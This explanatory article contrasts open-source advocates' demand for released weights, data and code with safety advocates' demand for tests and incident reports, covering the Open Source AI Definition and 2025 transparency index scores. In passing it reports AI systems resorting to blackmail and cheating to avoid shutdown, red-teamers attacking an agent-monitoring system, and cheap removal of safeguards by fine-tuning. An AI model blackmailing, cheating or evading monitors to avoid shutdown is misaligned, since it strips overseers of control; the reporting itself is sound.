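# What Transparency Means to Open-Source AI Advocates and to AI Safety Advocates

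## Two demands that share one word

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means that people outside a company can learn about the systems it builds. Two groups of advocates have campaigned for more transparency, but they want to learn different things. Open-source advocates, whose ideas come from the software movement behind the Linux operating system, want component release, which means that developers make the parts of a model public so that anyone can run, study and change it. AI safety advocates worry about severe harm, such as engineered pathogens, attacks on infrastructure or systems that escape human control. They want safety disclosure, which means that developers publish or report their safety practices, test results and incidents.

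A developer can completely satisfy either open-source advocates or safety advocates and give the other group nothing, so a law or company pledge that mentions only "transparency" doesn't specify what the public will get to see. The difference begins with how developers make a model, because each stage produces something they can show or withhold.

### How developers make a model, and what they could show

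Developers start by gathering text, images or computer code, much of it from the web, and filtering it into a training dataset. They could show outsiders the dataset itself, a description of it, or the software that filtered it. Most keep the dataset private. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), a law review article on the separate parts of an AI system, cites the French company Mistral, which is known for releasing its models but declined to give details of the data behind one of them because the field was too competitive. The article adds that even a public dataset can hide choices about filtering, since developers often filter data with smaller models that outsiders cannot inspect.

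Training code then feeds the data through the model's architecture, the structure that determines how the model turns an input into an output. The code adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its data well. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with suitable hardware can use them to run it. Engineers count the arithmetic operations used in training, called FLOP, and some laws use the total to decide which models they cover. At this stage a developer could publish the code, the architecture, the weights, or all of them.

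*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compares training to compression that discards information, so nobody can reconstruct the full dataset from a model's weights. Its example is a model that overuses the word "delve". An outsider with the weights can guess that the habit came from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but cannot confirm it without the data.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model after its main training run, and it can add abilities or remove safeguards. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model too. A medical company can specialise it in diagnosis, and someone else can remove its refusals. In 2024, Nobel and colleagues estimated that a determined person could remove them for less than $200. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add in *Beyond the Binary*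 that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident. The developer cannot correct any of this by withdrawing the model, because other people already have copies.

Before release, many developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen. They could publish the results in a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. They could also publish a safety framework, which sets out their rules for finding and limiting severe risks across all their models. And they could allow third-party evaluation, in which outsiders test the model or the company's defences. METR, a nonprofit that does such work, reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new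 vulnerabilities.

Most people use the model as a service. The company runs it on its own or a partner's computers, adds standing instructions (the system prompt) and filters, and keeps logs. Some companies publish their system prompts. Companies seldom release logs and incident records, although these contain the best evidence of how a model behaves in real use. Nobel and colleagues observe that definitions of open software rarely, if ever, cover such records, so a model with public code and public weights can still be opaque once people are using it.

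The field sorts models by how much of this their developers release. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through the developer's service or its partners'. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, whether or not its training data and code are public. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a short explainer, gives the example of OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

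### The two demands compared

Both groups draw on the older idea that whoever builds a system should document what is in it. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset come with a document explaining why and how its makers collected it and what it contains. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that each model come with a short record of its intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. Both papers mainly address bias and misuse in ordinary applications. Openness advocates now ask for data documentation alongside the components, and the system cards that safety advocates read closely extend the model card to dangerous abilities.

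| | Component release | Safety disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer discloses | Weights, training data, code and architecture, or some of these | Safety framework, test results, risk assessments and incidents |
| To whom | Anyone who can download the files, usually under a licence | The public for some documents; regulators or chosen testers for others |
| When | Usually at release, and for good | Before release, at release and while the model is in use |
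| How an outsider can check it | Run the model, repeat tests on it and fine-tune it; with the data and code, try to retrain it | Compare the documents with the company's conduct; rely on third-party evaluation and whistleblowers |
| What it leaves hidden | What the developer tested and knew, what went wrong, and any unreleased models | Weights, data and code, and whatever the company redacts or never tested |

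Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, could both truthfully call themselves transparent, in different senses. Alder posts the weights of its new model for anyone to download and says nothing about safety tests. Birch publishes 200 pages of tests on its own model and keeps the weights on its servers.

A researcher who distrusts Alder can download the model and test, without anyone's permission, whether it helps with pathogens. But by then everyone else has the weights too, and the researcher still won't know whether Alder had already run the same test, seen a bad result and released the model anyway. A reader of Birch's 200 pages learns what Birch looked for and what it says it found, but can repeat the tests only through Birch's service, with its filters in place, for as long as Birch allows it.

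Real companies come close to both. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Meta had released the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave its highest grade to Anthropic, a closed-model company, partly for its relatively strong transparency, and ranked Mistral last. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the highest grade was a C+ and that the seven reviewers relied largely on what companies had published about their policies and research. Mistral objected that this approach penalises open-source efforts, because its customers can inspect its models and build in the controls they need.

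Mistral's objection is partly right, because an index built mainly on safety documents gives little credit for weights that outsiders can examine themselves. But a company that releases weights can also publish its tests, and Mistral had not answered the institute's survey. The institute is also not a neutral judge, since it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk.

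Safety disclosure has its own weakness, since the company usually controls what is released. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot of outside risk assessment, METR let participating companies drop out silently and request redactions. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose.

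### Why openness advocates want the components

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, judges a system by whether other people are free to study and modify it without asking permission, on the same footing as the original developer. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* applies that test to AI and describes the responsible development and use of AI as "a separate conversation". On this view, a model can be both dangerous and open source, just as a program can.

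Other openness advocates do argue from safety. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) combines both kinds of argument. It argues that open weights spare a university or a small company the cost of training a model from scratch and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It also argues that they let many people look for flaws, which is how open-source software earned trust. The foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, accepts that no developer can control weights after release and that openness alone does not guarantee trust.

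Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* goes further and calls openness an antidote to AI's dangers. Its signatories include people from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, Ai2, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. Ai2 and EleutherAI also practise what the statement recommends, and their OLMo and Pythia models were among the few that passed when volunteers tried out the Open Source Initiative's definition.

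The argument from many eyes is stronger for some parts of a model than for others. Outsiders with the weights can find a harmful behaviour, but Nobel and colleagues argue that without the training data they often cannot trace or fix its cause. They then have to go back to the developer, much as the customers of a closed model would. This is one reason the strictest openness advocates regard open weights as only part of what they want.

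### Why safety advocates want the tests and the incidents

Safety advocates want governments to know more about AI systems and their risks. The Institute for Law & AI argues that companies understand both far better than governments do and may be reluctant to volunteer bad news. Requiring companies to report serious incidents narrows that gap and gives governments evidence on questions where experts still disagree.

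The advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report to the state any critical safety incidents, as the law defines them. In July 2025, before the bill passed, Encode AI (2025) gave two main reasons for it, warning and accountability. On warning, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who backed the bill, pointed to evidence that advanced systems can resort to blackmail and cheating to avoid being shut down. On accountability, the bill would turn existing voluntary safety commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into legal duties.

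Later events supported the worry about voluntary promises. According to Axios, the 2026 safety index found that the same four developers (Google through its laboratory DeepMind) had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems crossed specified danger thresholds.

METR wants companies to disclose information about models they have not released. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argues that thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's wishes while in use inside the company. Component release does not help with these risks because they arise before any release. METR does not ask companies to share everything, and it acknowledges that transparency sometimes reduces security.

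The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research nonprofit, asks for whistleblower protections and for "know-your-customer" reporting by providers of advanced models. The two demands can conflict over this reporting. A company that runs its model as a service can record who uses it, but once the weights are public, people can run the model without becoming a customer of any company.

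For safety advocates, then, a test report tells people about a model's dangerous ability, but publishing the weights also gives them that ability. Even so, few safety groups campaign against open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes most of them as quietly neutral, though some back policies that would make open weights impossible in practice. The essay says open weights will probably prove unsustainable, but it favors saving political effort for the risk of AI escaping human control, where waiting for a first disaster could be fatal.

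### Shared demands and commercial interests

Some organisations make both demands. The Mozilla Foundation's *Support Mozilla’s Call for Trustworthy AI* asks for open-source collaboration and enforceable safety rules, and rejects self-regulation. A single release can also combine public weights with outside scrutiny of safety tests. METR, for example, reviewed the methods OpenAI used to test gpt-oss, an open-weight model.

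Both sides have money at stake. Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla and Nvidia signed an open letter in favour of open weights in July 2026. Nvidia designs the chips that many AI models run on, and cheap, plentiful models give more people a reason to buy chips. In September it agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue. Estrada (2026), writing in Fortune, attributes the price to Hugging Face's position at the centre of open-source AI. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that users would not need Nvidia hardware.

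Closed-model companies make their money by controlling access to their models. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026), by Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the revenue. Krikorian finds it notable that the loudest safety arguments came just as models were getting cheap, but says this is no evidence of a conspiracy. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for relying on disclosure rather than the technical mandates of an earlier bill. A company in Anthropic's position can publish a safety framework and report its incidents without releasing the weights its business depends on.

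## The Open Source AI Definition and the dispute over training data

The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024, is the most prominent attempt to write down what openness advocates mean by transparency. Under the initiative's older definition of open-source software, a program must come with its source code in the form a programmer would prefer for changing it. AI had no obvious equivalent, because nobody writes a model's weights by hand. The initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives this gap as the reason for a new definition.

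### What a developer must release

The definition begins with four freedoms taken from the free software movement. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works and inspect its components, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes.

People need the right materials to exercise these freedoms, so the Open Source Initiative also lists what developers must release. They must release the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings; the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data; and "data information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

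These requirements are the same whether a company calls its release a system, a model or a set of weights, so a company that publishes only weights cannot call them "open source weights" under the definition. To meet the definition, a company also cannot limit who uses the model or for what, although it may require people who modify the model to release their versions on the same terms.

### How data information differs from the data

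Data information is a description of all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share. It must explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list any data that is available publicly or from third parties, sometimes for a fee, and say where to get it.

Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on patient scans that it cannot legally publish. With a full description of the data, a second hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients and train a comparable model. But it could not check the original scans for labelling errors, or retrain the original model without a few of them to see what changed.

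In its published answers, the initiative says developers must share any training data that the law lets everyone copy and redistribute. The definition itself requires developers only to list public data and say where to find it, and BigDATAwire (2024) reported at the time of the release that developers did not have to make the training data available. The difference matters because web pages disappear, and a list of dead links is much less useful to an outsider than a copy of the data.

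Developers also judge for themselves which data they cannot share. The initiative reviews licences and other legal documents but has ruled out checking individual AI systems. If a company withheld data to keep it from competitors but cited privacy, the initiative would not examine the claim.

### The case for requiring the data

Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends the rights of software users, objected within days. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) argued that the public cannot repeat the scientific process of building a model without its training sets, and that a system nobody else can rebuild should not be called open source. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition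 that lets developers keep it secret makes no sense.

Other critics worried about trust. "No data, no trust. No data, no security," wrote a contributor to a mailing list of Debian (2024), the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux. One security problem is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a training set. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) itself lists checking for poisoning among the reasons people who build on a model need to know about its data. A description of the data does little to help with that check, because a developer cannot describe planted examples it never noticed.

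The Free Software Foundation, whose definition of free software is the source of the four freedoms, has taken a similarly strict position. In its slides for the FOSDEM conference, it said that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust it.

### The case for accepting a description

The Open Source Initiative rejects the comparison between training data and source code. People write the Linux kernel's source code, and anyone can reliably rebuild the program from it. A language model picks up its behaviour during training, and even its makers struggle to repeat a training run exactly. Researchers can also change a finished model by fine-tuning its weights, without going back to the data.

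The initiative's other arguments are legal. Patients may agree to let a developer train on their records but not publish them. EU copyright law allows some training on protected works without allowing redistribution. Copyright also varies between countries, so a dataset that is lawful to share in one may be unlawful to share in another. Very large datasets always contain some protected material by accident, and the initiative argues that a model should not lose its open-source status when someone finds it. If the definition required all the data, open-source AI would shrink to the few systems that developers can train on freely shareable material, while closed-model companies kept training on everything else.

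EleutherAI's Pythia was an example of this problem, since its dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States. According to the Open Source Initiative, the people drafting the definition wanted to know whether leaving out a requirement for datasets would let Pythia qualify without also admitting Meta's Llama, xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Phi. Volunteers' tests of the draft showed that it would. Pythia passed, and Llama 2, Grok and Phi-2 failed.

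The initiative had decided that a definition was pointless if no existing system could meet it. Kühn thought this was working backwards and argued that it favoured companies with models already on the market. The initiative's own history of the process partly supports him. The board set a deadline of October 2024, partly because it feared that EU regulators would write a definition first, and required the drafters to name real systems that qualified. In early 2024, working groups voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share a system. Training code, architecture and weights came out as "required" and training datasets as "maybe required". The initiative acknowledges that it drew the line above "maybe required" arbitrarily, as a hypothesis to test.

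The suspicion that large companies captured the process is harder to support. Llama 2 failed even though two of the eight members of the group that examined it worked for Meta. All the models that passed, except Google's T5, came from research groups.

The defenders have the better argument about modifying a model, since a company can adapt one to its own work without ever seeing the original data. The critics have the better argument about studying a model, because explaining why it behaves as it does is harder without the data, as the problem of tracing a flaw to its cause has shown. The Open Source Initiative's own best example supports the critics on this point. *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), by Katie Steen-James, describes a study in which researchers added new information to the training data of Ai2's OLMo and watched the model memorise or forget it. They could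 do this because Ai2 had released the full dataset and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A developer could meet the definition without releasing either.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Version 1.0 of the definition is still in force, and its critics have not agreed on a replacement. In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a Debian developer who had been in the Llama 2 working group, proposed that Debian treat models without their original training data as failing its free software guidelines. That would have kept them out of the main section of its archive, even if they met the initiative's definition. Eight other developers supported the proposal, but Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) page lists it as withdrawn. The Free Software Foundation has not finished its own criteria. For now, the Free Software Directory's *Machine Learning Team* rates only the software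 in AI applications, not the data or models.

Some critics think writing the definition was a mistake. FOSS Force (2025) interviewed two of them a year after its release. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original software definition, observed that most AI vendors had not accepted the initiative as an authority. Amanda Brock, who runs the British industry group OpenUK, argued that openness has a clear meaning only for single components such as software, data and weights. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the definition "did not gain support". Brock has long opposed the definition, so this conclusion comes from one side of the dispute. It also does not account for backers such as EleutherAI, whose executive director, Stella Biderman, told Capacity Media that the definition would promote transparency among the largest developers.

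TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that in June 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries also rejected a binary split between open and closed, and called for a shared vocabulary of openness. The Open Source Initiative, by contrast, treats open source as a threshold that a system either meets or does not. In October 2026 it held a meeting in Raleigh, North Carolina, the first in a series that its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes as discussions of the definition's future.

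### A graded alternative

In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), researchers at the Linux Foundation and elsewhere, propose grading openness instead of setting a single threshold. They divide a release into 17 components and sort them into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below.

Class III, "Open Model", the lowest class, requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card (a short summary of the training data). Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code used to prepare them, a research paper and checkpoints from the middle of training.

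The grades measure how complete a release is. The framework is as strict about licences as the definition, and a restrictive licence on any required component disqualifies the release from that class. The only exception is training data, which developers must provide for Class I but may provide under any licence or none. This exception deals with some of the copyright problem, but not with medical records or other data that a developer cannot legally share at all.

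| | Open Source AI Definition | Class III | Class II | Class I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Training code | Required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Code that prepared the data | Required | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Information about the data | Enough to build an equivalent system | Data card | Data card | Data card |
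| Training datasets | List or description | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Evaluation results and model card | Not required | Required | Required | Required |

A model can pass one test and fail the other. A Class II model can fail the definition if its developer withheld the code that filtered the data, and a model that meets the definition can fall short even of Class III if its developer published no evaluation results.

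No official body checks whether a model passes either test. Under the framework, developers classify their own models with an online tool, and anyone who disagrees can file a dispute. The initiative says that its trial results are not certifications. In that trial, most of the volunteers who reviewed 13 supposedly open systems could not reach a conclusion because they could not find the necessary documents online.

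### Restrictive licences and open-washing

Llama 2, an open-weight model, fails both tests. In the initiative's trial, it was among the models that lacked required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both. White and colleagues do not count its licence as open source because it limits use. That is enough to exclude Llama 2 under the framework, even if its training data were published.

Later Llama licences kept such limits. Slides from a 2025 meeting of the initiative's affiliates, published in Joomla Community Magazine, quote the Llama 3.2 terms. The terms prohibit several kinds of use, including helping to plan activities that risk death or bodily harm. They also deny people and companies based in the EU rights to the models that handle both images and text.

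OLMo passed the initiative's trial. It also has a public dataset and checkpoints, which are among the components that the framework requires for Class I but not for Class II, although its formal class would depend on the licence of every component.

Open-washing means describing a model as open source when it is not. A company gains goodwill from the label, and sometimes legal relief, because the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties. The initiative hoped that a clear definition would discourage this. A year later, the initiative reported that many people still used "open source AI" to mean open weights only, which Perens took as a sign of failure. As Kühn pointed out, the initiative never secured a trademark on "open source", so it cannot stop Meta or anyone else from using the term.

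Some mislabelling is unintentional. White and colleagues cite a finding that about 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence. They add that many developers do not realise that open-source licences were designed for software, and that weights are closer to data. Some people fine-tune a model with a restrictive licence and release the result under an open one, which they have no legal right to do.

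Better licences could clear up part of this confusion. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models. *For Approval*, the request for the initiative to approve the licence, lists 19 Nvidia models that already use it. But a permissive licence only settles what people may do with the files they receive, and the company still chooses which files to release.

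### What the definition leaves out

The definition does not require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish the results of tests they have run, assess risks or report incidents. Its closest requirement is that developers release the code used to validate and test the model during development, though they need not release the scores.

The initiative made this choice deliberately because it treats responsible development as a separate matter. It points out that nothing in the definition prevents a developer from behaving responsibly. It also lists "Transparency & Safety" among the benefits of open-source AI, arguing that openness helps auditors and speeds up safety research. On this view, outsiders do the safety work once they have the components.

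Some of the definition's requirements would help safety advocates. For instance, a developer must explain how it filtered its training data, so outsiders could learn whether it had removed material on making pathogens.

However, the definition rules out one safety measure. A developer cannot ban dangerous uses in the licence, because people must be free to use the system for any purpose. Llama 3.2's ban on using it to plan activities that risk death or injury is incompatible with the definition, just as a ban on commercial use would be. The initiative's reviewers thought BLOOM, a model built by a large research collaboration, would probably pass if its makers changed the terms of its licence, which restricts use. Such restrictions give a developer legal grounds to act against a business that ignores them, though they are unlikely to stop a terrorist.

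Suppose Alder, the hypothetical company that posted its weights and said nothing about safety tests, now adds its training code and a thorough description of its data. With suitable licences, its model would meet the definition. Outsiders could study the model far more closely than before, but they would still know nothing about Alder's own safety tests. Alder also would not have to tell anyone if it later learned that someone had used the model in an attack.

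The Model Openness Framework comes somewhat closer to what safety advocates want, because every class requires evaluation results and a model card. White and colleagues recommend that the card cover risks and steps taken to reduce them, but they leave the choice of tests to the developer. A developer that never tested for dangerous abilities could still reach Class I with scores for accuracy and speed.

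## The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what large companies disclose about the parts of their models and their safety practices, while the Open Source AI Definition and the Model Openness Framework set out what developers should release. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks.

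Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the index. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aimed to bring evidence to a debate the researchers considered muddled and to track whether companies were becoming more or less transparent. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14.

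### How companies earn points

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, including data, computing power, code and cost. The 30 model indicators cover the model's properties, abilities and risks, and how the company releases it. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens once people use the model, including monitoring and usage policies.

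Every indicator counts equally, so a company earns one point for releasing its weights, one for releasing its training code, and one for publishing a list of updates. Weights and training code, which openness advocates care about most apart from data, together make up 2% of the total score.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies in spring 2025. Seven (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) wrote their own reports, answering each indicator for their flagship model. The researchers used public sources to write reports for six others (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) that they considered too important to leave out. The remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, did not take part. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

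Two researchers scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies could then reply, and their corrections and new information raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into taking part. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. Wan and colleagues think the gap is mainly because companies could use their reports to publish facts that the researchers could not find. Those six companies also seem to have been less open to begin with. They averaged 3.5 points on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as weights or terms of use, while the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6.

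Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which hosts the index, has partnerships with Google and IBM. The researchers say these did not affect the scores. CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects all 13 reports, so readers can check this claim.

### How much transparency fell

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Stanford HAI's plain-language summary of the index, gives the researchers' conclusion in its title. But the drop from 58 to 41 is not a like-for-like comparison, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the rest were adapted, often with stricter requirements. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for a general description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages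 of development.

The set of companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index and averaged about 22. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49.

The earlier rise, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, was also due in large part to a change of method. In 2023 the researchers used only information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports, and the companies published new information on an average of about 17 indicators each.

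Even so, some companies clearly disclosed less in 2025. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, and its score fell from 60 to 31. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, partly because its flagship model was now closed. The share of companies that agreed to write reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Transparency probably declined, but the headline scores cannot show by how much.

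Wan and colleagues published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, and in July of that year the index's website still listed no newer edition. They expect the next edition to show that developers are more transparent about their training data, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of it. OpenAI has since published such a summary for GPT-5.2. The summary gives the amount of video in the training data as between 10,000 and 1 million hours. The index's indicator on data size requires a figure for each type of data, so a range that wide would not earn the point.

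### Component and safety scores compared

A company's total score combines indicators for both demands, so it does not show which one the company meets. Wan and colleagues also published percentages for 15 smaller groups of indicators, six of which match the two demands fairly well. Data properties, compute and model information concern the components. Risks, model mitigations (steps taken in training to reduce risks) and post-deployment monitoring concern safety. The matching of groups to demands and the averages below are this reference's own.

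DeepSeek, for example, scored 20% on data properties because it disclosed the size of its training data but met none of the other four indicators. It scored 44% on compute and 75% on model information, for a component average of 46%. On safety, it scored 20% on both risks and mitigations and 0% on monitoring, for an average of 13%.

| Company | Flagship model | Report written by | Total score | Component average | Safety average |
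|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open-weight | Company | 95 | 100 | 93 |
| AI21 Labs | Open-weight | Company | 66 | 32 | 64 |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | Researchers | 32 | 46 | 13 |
| Meta | Open-weight | Company | 31 | 39 | 16 |
| Alibaba | Open-weight | Researchers | 26 | 35 | 0 |
| Writer | Closed | Company | 72 | 72 | 55 |
| Anthropic | Closed | Researchers | 46 | 8 | 66 |
| Google | Closed | Company | 41 | 4 | 34 |
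| Amazon | Closed | Company | 39 | 4 | 52 |
| OpenAI | Closed | Company | 35 | 0 | 70 |
| Mistral | Closed | Researchers | 18 | 0 | 21 |
| Midjourney | Closed | Researchers | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Closed | Researchers | 14 | 4 | 0 |

OpenAI and DeepSeek have similar totals, 35 and 32, but earned their points in very different areas. OpenAI met 12 of the 17 safety indicators and none of the 18 component indicators. DeepSeek met 2 safety indicators and 8 component indicators. OpenAI resembles the hypothetical company Birch, and DeepSeek resembles Alder.

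The pattern holds when the averages are calculated differently. Weighting every indicator equally, instead of every group, lowers Alibaba's component score from 35 to 28 and Meta's from 39 to 33, but every company remains stronger on the same side. Adding the group on how companies acquire data lowers DeepSeek's component score to 39 and raises Anthropic's to 13.

Who wrote each company's report could matter more. The researchers wrote the reports for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic, and may have missed facts that those companies would have supplied. But OpenAI wrote its own report and still scored zero on all three component groups. Those scores are for o3, the closed model it submitted, not gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released later that year.

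The component average is also an imperfect measure of component release. Most of its indicators measure whether a company describes the parts of a model, for instance by stating how many chips it trained on. The indicators for releasing weights and code belong to other groups. All five open-weight developers earned the point for weights, but only IBM earned the one for code.

### Why open-weight developers score higher overall

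Wan and colleagues found that open-weight developers outscored closed ones on average, both overall and in each of the three domains (upstream, model and downstream). This seems to contradict the low safety averages of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, but it comes from two unusual companies. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which the researchers consider the most influential open-weight developers, average 30. (Another passage of the paper gives 82.5 and 25.3, but the published scores fit the first pair.)

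The five open-weight developers average 50 overall, and the eight closed ones average 35. The open-weight developers' median is lower, however, at 32 compared with 37 for the closed ones.

Open-weight developers average 51 on components, against 11 for closed developers, but both groups average 37 on safety. In this sample, companies that released their weights usually said more about how they built their models, but they were no more or less likely to disclose their safety work.

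A company's customers may affect its transparency more than its release policy does. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and Writer does so with a closed model. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, so they want to know about its data, tests and safeguards. But 13 companies are too few to separate the effect of customers from that of company size or how advanced the models are.

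### Whether the index rewards good disclosures

One objection to the index is that it counts disclosures without judging their quality. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, which prints the scoring rules beside IBM's answers, gives the objection some support. Under several rules, a company earns a point by saying that it doesn't do what the rule asks about or has no information on it. IBM earned one point for stating that it does not work with any government on testing its models after release, and three more for stating that it had no data on how people outside the company use its models.

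Another indicator covers risk test results from before and after safety training, which would show how much the training helped. IBM said it had no "before" results because the model was unsuitable for the tests until it had safety training. The scorers accepted this and gave IBM the point. The paper lists IBM as one of only three companies that publish evaluations of how well their mitigations work, although IBM had not published such an evaluation.

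The scorers also do not seem to have checked whether the reported numbers were consistent with each other. IBM reported training its model on 768 chips over 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours. Running all 768 continuously for that time would take about 2.2 million chip-hours. IBM may have paused the training or used fewer chips for part of it. The report does not explain the gap, and IBM still earned full marks for compute.

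Safety advocates are more concerned about what the tests cover. IBM earned all five points for risks by testing for explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. The list does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, although "harmful information" might cover some of these. Anthropic and OpenAI, which test for such dangers, earned three points each.

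The indicators on incidents are similarly limited, because no indicator requires a company to publish an actual incident. A company earns the point on misuse by having a policy for receiving and disclosing reports. Under IBM's policy, the team tries to respond to critical cases within 48 hours and may then disclose them.

But the scorers did not accept every answer. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI's statement that its data came from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers scored zero on the indicator for how companies acquire data. A similarly general statement in CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also scored zero. To get credit for repeatable risk tests, a company had to publish the code and prompts, and only IBM met this standard.

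A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. It means that the scorers could not find the company's answers to specific questions. Readers still have to look at a high-scoring company's answers to learn whether its safety work is any good.

### Monitoring a model that anyone can download

One could also object that the monitoring indicators favour closed models, since a developer cannot see how people use downloaded copies. On this view, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored zero on monitoring because they released their weights.

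A company can meet all seven indicators without seeing how anyone uses its model. They cover rewards for people who find flaws, a process for reporting flaws, legal protection for outside researchers, policies on security and misuse incidents, cooperation with governments on testing, and user feedback. IBM met all seven with an open-weight model, and AI21 Labs met five. IBM's misuse policy explicitly covers the downloadable versions of its model.

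DeepSeek and Alibaba could also have earned four of the seven points by stating that they had no reward programme, no process for reporting flaws, no legal protection for researchers and no cooperation with governments. DeepSeek had a chance to add such statements when it discussed its initial scores with the index's researchers.

The objection does apply to information about use. When IBM filed its report, its programme for reporting harmful responses covered only those that came through IBM's own products. The index awards points to developers who say they have no usage data, so that it doesn't penalise them for what they cannot see. This is fair to open-weight developers, but it gives a company that knows nothing about how people use its model the same credit as one that publishes detailed figures.

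### What IBM's score shows about the two demands

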